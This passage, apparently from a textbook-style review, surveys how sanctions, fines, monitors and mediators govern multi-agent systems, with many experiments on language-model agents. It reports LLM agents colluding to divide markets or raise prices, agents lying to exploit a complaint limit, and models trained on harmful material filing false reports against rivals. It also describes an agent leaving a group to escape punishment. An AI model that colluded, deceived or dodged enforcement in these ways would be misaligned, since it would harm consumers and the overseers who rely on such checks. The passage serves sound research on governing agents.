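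In Magentix, the Norm Enforcer also sanctions an agent that voluntarily leaves a role with an obligation unmet. But if the platform expels the agent, the published algorithm deletes its obligations without applying the sanctions for them. A buyer that owed a large sum could therefore escape the sanction for not paying by committing a minor offence that leads to expulsion. The designer could close this gap by applying outstanding sanctions on expulsion too.

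Automatic execution stops the regress among the agents, because the Norm Enforcer applies sanctions without having to be threatened or paid. Enforcement still depends on whoever operates the platform. A marketplace that earns commission from a large seller may prefer to leave sanctions against that seller switched off, and the software will follow whatever rules it is given.

It also works only for violations that the platform can recognise. Criado and colleagues acknowledge that some violations happen outside the institution's boundaries and that some norms are ambiguous. They plan to handle these cases with intelligent enforcer agents that can negotiate and resolve conflicts. An enforcer with this discretion can also decide that punishing a violation is not worth the effort.

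## Sanctions on agents built from language models

Developers now often build agents from large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue the text they are given. The developer describes the agent's role in ordinary language in a *prompt*, and the model responds with the agent's next action. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts this approach with older multi-agent systems, which used monitors, fines and exclusion to enforce norms. Developers now write the norms into the prompt and enforce them mostly by guiding the model before it acts.

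Nobody can look up what an agent built from a language model wants. The developer of the selfish buyer in the auction could read in its program that it applied its desires before its obligations, but a language model contains no such list. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) points out that economic models of enforcement often assume fixed preferences, whereas training and prompting shape a language model's behaviour, which can change in unexpected ways. Collecting a fine therefore affects a model's behaviour only if the model acts on the loss. Mentioning a fine in the prompt might also change its behaviour, even if nobody ever collects one.

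### Fines for dividing a market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested fines in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms sell two products, A and B. Firm 1 can make A for \$40 a unit and B for \$50, and Firm 2 has the opposite costs. Each can make up to 100 units a round. In the earlier experiment that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate, the price of a product with total output $Q$ is

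$$P = 100 - Q/2$$

The profits per round work out as follows:

| What the firms do | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compete: each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other | \$1,444 | \$1,444 |
| Divide the market: each makes 60 units of its cheaper product only | \$1,800 | \$1,800 |
| Firm 1 breaks the division by adding 20 units of B | \$2,000 | \$1,200 |

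The first row is the Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm can gain by changing its output alone. Dividing the market earns each firm \$356 more than competing. Either firm could earn another \$200 in the short run by entering the other's market, but the other might retaliate, so both may stay out of each other's markets without exchanging any messages.

A language model ran each firm, with a prompt to maximise the firm's long-run profit. It saw the recent history of prices, quantities and profits, and could keep notes from one round to the next. The researchers compared three regimes:

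- In the *ungoverned* regime, the prompt contained no rule about competition.
- In the *constitutional* regime, the prompt also contained a written ban on collusion, market division and restricting output. It warned that someone might monitor the firms, but no penalty followed.
- In the *institutional* regime, one program checked the firms' output for signs of collusion, such as heavy specialisation. Another moved offenders from a warning to a fine and, in persistent cases, to a temporary suspension. A fine took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of \$200. Each firm received a notice of its status every round and could regain good standing by diversifying.

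The two enforcement programs followed fixed rules and did not use a language model. Their fines were large enough in principle that a firm expecting to pay 35% of \$1,800, or \$630, in six rounds out of ten would do better to compete.

The researchers paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each with itself and with each of the others. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times under each regime, for 90 runs per regime. They graded every run from tier 0, no evidence of collusion, to tier 4, severe collusion. Under competition, a firm would put 64% of its output into its cheaper product. A run reaches tier 4 if either firm puts more than about 84% of its output into one product, or if one firm comes to dominate a product.

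| Regime | Mean tier (standard deviation) | Runs in tier 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ungoverned | 3.10 (1.06) | 50.0% |
| Constitutional | 3.02 (1.05) | 44.4% |
| Institutional | 1.82 (0.93) | 5.6% |

Enforcement lowered the mean by 1.20 tiers compared with the written rule. The published standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.5 tiers, if all runs are treated as independent. The written rule lowered the mean by only 0.08 tiers, which could easily be due to chance. Runs of the same pairing probably resemble one another, so the researchers also compared the six pairings' averages. Enforcement lowered all six, which gives a p-value of 0.031, the smallest this test can produce with six pairs.

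The effect of the written rule depended on the model. It lowered Grok-4 Fast's mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60. With 15 runs in each case, these averages are uncertain, but a designer could not assume that two models would respond to the same ban in the same way.

This is fairly strong evidence that external enforcement can change the behaviour of agents that nobody built to care about competition. But the enforcers had advantages that an open society may lack. They saw everything the firms produced, could deduct fines directly from profits, and dealt with firms that could neither leave nor return under another name.

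Most firms received a warning or fine despite the threat of being fined. The institution issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one enforcement action. The first action took effect around round 5 on average. The improvement may therefore have come more from firms adjusting after a warning or fine than from firms avoiding one.

### The fine or the notice

The institutional regime changed both the firms' payoffs and the text in their prompts. The notices reported a firm's status and included the advice "Diversify across commodities; avoid durable market division/specialisation." The collusion tiers measure specialisation and concentration, so a model that followed this advice would get a better score even if it ignored the fines.

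The written rule also banned specialisation but had little effect, so a bare instruction was not enough. The notices, however, were more specific and changed every round. In one published notice, from round 25, a firm read that penalties were being applied at 100% of its profits, although the same notice listed its most recent penalty as round 11. A model that believed the first statement would have responded to a loss it was apparently no longer suffering.

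The design cannot separate these effects. Separating them would require at least two more conditions, one in which firms received the notices but kept their money, and another in which they lost the money but received no advice to diversify. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran a small test that varied parts of the institution, including how prominent the fines were, but they used it to choose their settings and did not report its results.

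It is also unclear how much the firms gained by specialising. In the experiment that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues replicated, firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. By the formula above, each firm would then earn about \$1,438 a round, slightly less than by competing, and consumers would pay \$57.50 instead of \$63.33. In the new experiment, the two ungoverned firms together earned an average of \$79,829 per run, as much as they would have earned in 27.6 rounds of competition. If a run lasted 28 rounds or more, they would have earned more by competing.

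When behaviour brings no extra profit, a fine does not have to outweigh any gain to deter it. We may therefore learn less from the experiment about deterring profitable misconduct than its collusion scores suggest.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, comes closer to comparing a warning with a change in payoffs. Two firms run by DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 periods, and each sees both prices and its own sales and profit. Competition, in the sense of a Nash equilibrium, would give a price of about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93. Garra tried three interventions:

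- A warning in the prompt reduced prices above the competitive level but did not eliminate them.
- A regulator that deducted expected damages from the firms' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, even under the prompt that had produced the higher prices.
- A third firm that entered the market and set random prices had the strongest effect.

Joseph Harrington's economic model of cartels inspired the damages. In that model, a fixed fine does not affect the price a cartel eventually settles on, because the fine stays the same however much the cartel overcharges. Damages that grow with the overcharge do lower the price. The institutional regime's percentage fines also grew with profit, but a firm paid the same percentage whether it earned that profit by colluding or by competing.

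Garra's result favours changing payoffs over issuing warnings, but it comes from a single model, and Garra calls the evidence preliminary. The strength of a warning and the size of a deduction can't be measured on the same scale, so a sterner warning might have worked better.

The same experiment shows that the wording of a prompt can greatly affect prices without any sanction. Garra ran it 21 times with each of two prompts, both of which asked for the highest long-run profit. The first emphasised not undermining profitability, and the second mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. The average price ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second.

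Fish and colleagues had tested the effect of text more directly in an earlier study, which Garra partly reproduced. They rewound finished simulations and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. When they restarted the simulations, the agents set higher prices, although the market had not changed.

Another useful test would be to stop the fines halfway through a run. If firms went back to dividing the market, their compliance would depend on continued enforcement. *PAVE* (2026) reviews earlier work on authority and sanctions among language-model agents and notes that none of it examined compliance after enforcement stopped.

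### Joining a group that can punish

In Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, the agents themselves decide whether to punish. Seven copies of the same model play a public goods game like the one de Lima and colleagues used. A game has 15 rounds, and each round goes like this:

1. Every agent gets 20 tokens and joins one of two groups. Members of the first can punish and reward one another, and members of the second cannot.
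2. Each agent decides how many tokens to put into its group's pool, which the game multiplies by 1.6 before sharing it out equally.
3. Every agent gets another 20 tokens. In the sanctioning group, it can spend some of them on other members. One token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and one spent on punishment costs the recipient three.

Each of the seven agents ends the round with 52 tokens if all join the same group and contribute everything, and with 40 if nobody contributes. But an agent that keeps its 20 tokens while the others contribute theirs gains 15.4 tokens compared with contributing. If each of the other six spent one token on punishing it, the agent would lose 18, which is enough to deter a selfish agent that expects the punishment.

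No written rule requires a contribution. Members of the sanctioning group see what the others contributed and decide for themselves whether to react. Agents get new numbers every round, so they cannot build up a reputation. The prompt does not set them a goal, not even to earn as many tokens as possible.

The researchers compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They tested most models five times, between January and March 2025. These four show the range:

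| Model | Type | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.7 ± 2.8 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 ± 1.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium) | Reasoning | 11.1 ± 1.0 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 ± 8.2 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The figures after "±" are standard deviations. They may not measure variation between runs, because the paper gives one even for the contributions of a model that was run only once.

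The agents chose their own groups, so the experiment cannot show that sanctions made Llama cooperate. A model already inclined to contribute may have chosen the sanctioning group for that reason. A fair comparison would assign some agents to each group. Llama and GPT-4o also hardly punished anyone, whereas people in the original human experiment gave out 1.66 punishments for every reward. The possibility of punishment may have been enough to make the two models contribute, but they may have done so for other reasons.

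A further test makes deterrence a less likely explanation for Llama's contributions. The researchers reduced the penalty for each token spent on punishment from three tokens to one. If each of the other six agents had then spent one token to punish a free-rider, the free-rider would have lost only 6 tokens, well below its gain of 15.4, although the others could have spent more. Llama's average contribution stayed at 18.8.

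o1-mini did not follow the payoffs closely either. When the researchers raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, contributing became cheaper, but o1-mini's average contribution fell from 5.4 tokens to 1.4. When they kept the payoffs and described the game as a community project, the share of decisions in which it contributed 5 tokens or fewer fell from 69% to 46%. The researchers regard the main patterns as robust to such changes. However, each variation had only one run, and 23 percentage points is a large change to get from wording.

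One o1-mini agent did respond to being punished, by leaving the sanctioning group. It joined that group in the first round, contributed 10 tokens and ended with a loss of about 10.7 after others punished it. It then moved to the group without sanctions and contributed nothing. In its explanation, it contrasted the earlier loss with its positive payoffs since moving. Such explanations are weak evidence of what caused a decision, since an o1-preview agent wrote that it would contribute 20 tokens and then contributed 10. But the move resembles what happened in the simulated market, where high fines kept cautious agents out.

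A penalty can also fail to change a model's behavior as intended if the model miscalculates. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested a marketplace that tolerates a small rate of complaints against each merchant, since some complaints are false. A rational merchant would lie as often as it could without exceeding that limit. A language model instructed to exploit the limit lied far too often, with fabrication rates of 0.47 to 0.77, and its reputation collapsed. The penalty reduced the model's influence but did not bring its lying down to the level that would have served it best.

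### When agents misuse the power to punish

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares a public goods game with and without a punishment stage, which the 2025 experiment did not do. Adding punishment slightly lowered contributions. The agents often punished the wrong members. In models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, agents that contributed more received more punishment. The estimated slope of punishment on contribution was 0.62 for the smallest model and 0.41 for the largest.

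A selfish agent that understood this pattern would contribute less. The agents do not seem to have punished out of revenge, since the punishment an agent received was almost unrelated to the punishment it gave in the next round. The paper treats the result as secondary and in need of replication. Another program converted the agents' free-text answers into numbers, which could have introduced errors. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that agents that can punish will punish free-riders.

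Ye and Steinhardt found more deliberate misuse of sanctions. They simulated social media marketing, competing chatbot services and a shared fishery. Half the agents in each simulation were "bad" because the researchers had either trained the model on harmful material from unrelated fields, such as bad medical advice, or prompted it to win at all costs. Agents could report one another for breaking the norms, and in the simplest version any agent that was reported was removed immediately.

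In the marketing and chatbot simulations, agents trained on the harmful material filed false reports against competitors, though nobody had trained them to do so, and the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate. Overfishing by one agent reduces the stock for the others, so even a selfish agent benefits from reporting it. The bottling plant's unit agent had a similar reason to correct a faulty valve.

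Ye and Steinhardt improved the system by keeping a reliability score for every agent and increasing the penalty for repeated false reports. Their best version removed the same share of bad agents as the simple one, but removed good agents at half the rate. Removing an agent, like blocking an upload at the conference, also stops it regardless of how it responds to payoffs. The system still has to determine which reports are true, and in the simulations another language model judged violations.

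Agents may also avoid creating sanctions. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that groups of language-model agents agreed on themselves with rules that an outside optimisation program produced. In a public goods game, the program produced a rule to spend one token to punish anyone who had contributed less than 10. A group of agents agreed on a minimum contribution of 1% of each player's wealth, which was supposed to be enforced automatically. But the simulation had no way to enforce it, so each agent read the rule and decided whether to comply.

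### Trading through a mediator

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares sanctions with other ways of protecting a market. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produce one of three goods and barter for the other two. A unit costs 1 point to make and is worth 3 to an agent that needs it. An agent that makes two units and trades them for one of each good it needs gains 4 points, but a trading partner can take its goods and give nothing in return.

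Unlike the public goods experiment, this one gave the agents explicit preferences. The prompt stated that an agent had no loyalty to others and no obligation to cooperate, and its only goal was to maximise its own points. The researchers ran eight versions of the market for 200 rounds and gradually introduced up to 16 disruptive agents. In one version, agents could pay to punish one another. In another, they could sign contracts with a penalty of 6 points, which the simulation collected for the victim. A third used warnings and fines adapted from the *Institutional AI* experiment.

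The best-performing version used mediation. Agents could hand a trade to a neutral program, which could deliver both sides' goods or cancel the exchange. The researchers then wrote six successive prompts for hostile agents to find the most damaging attack. The strongest attack reduced honest agents' points by 13.3%, but trading did not collapse.

The mediator, like the third party that held the bicycle until the buyer paid, protects a trade regardless of how a language model weighs a possible fine. But the agents must be willing to hand the trade over to the mediator.
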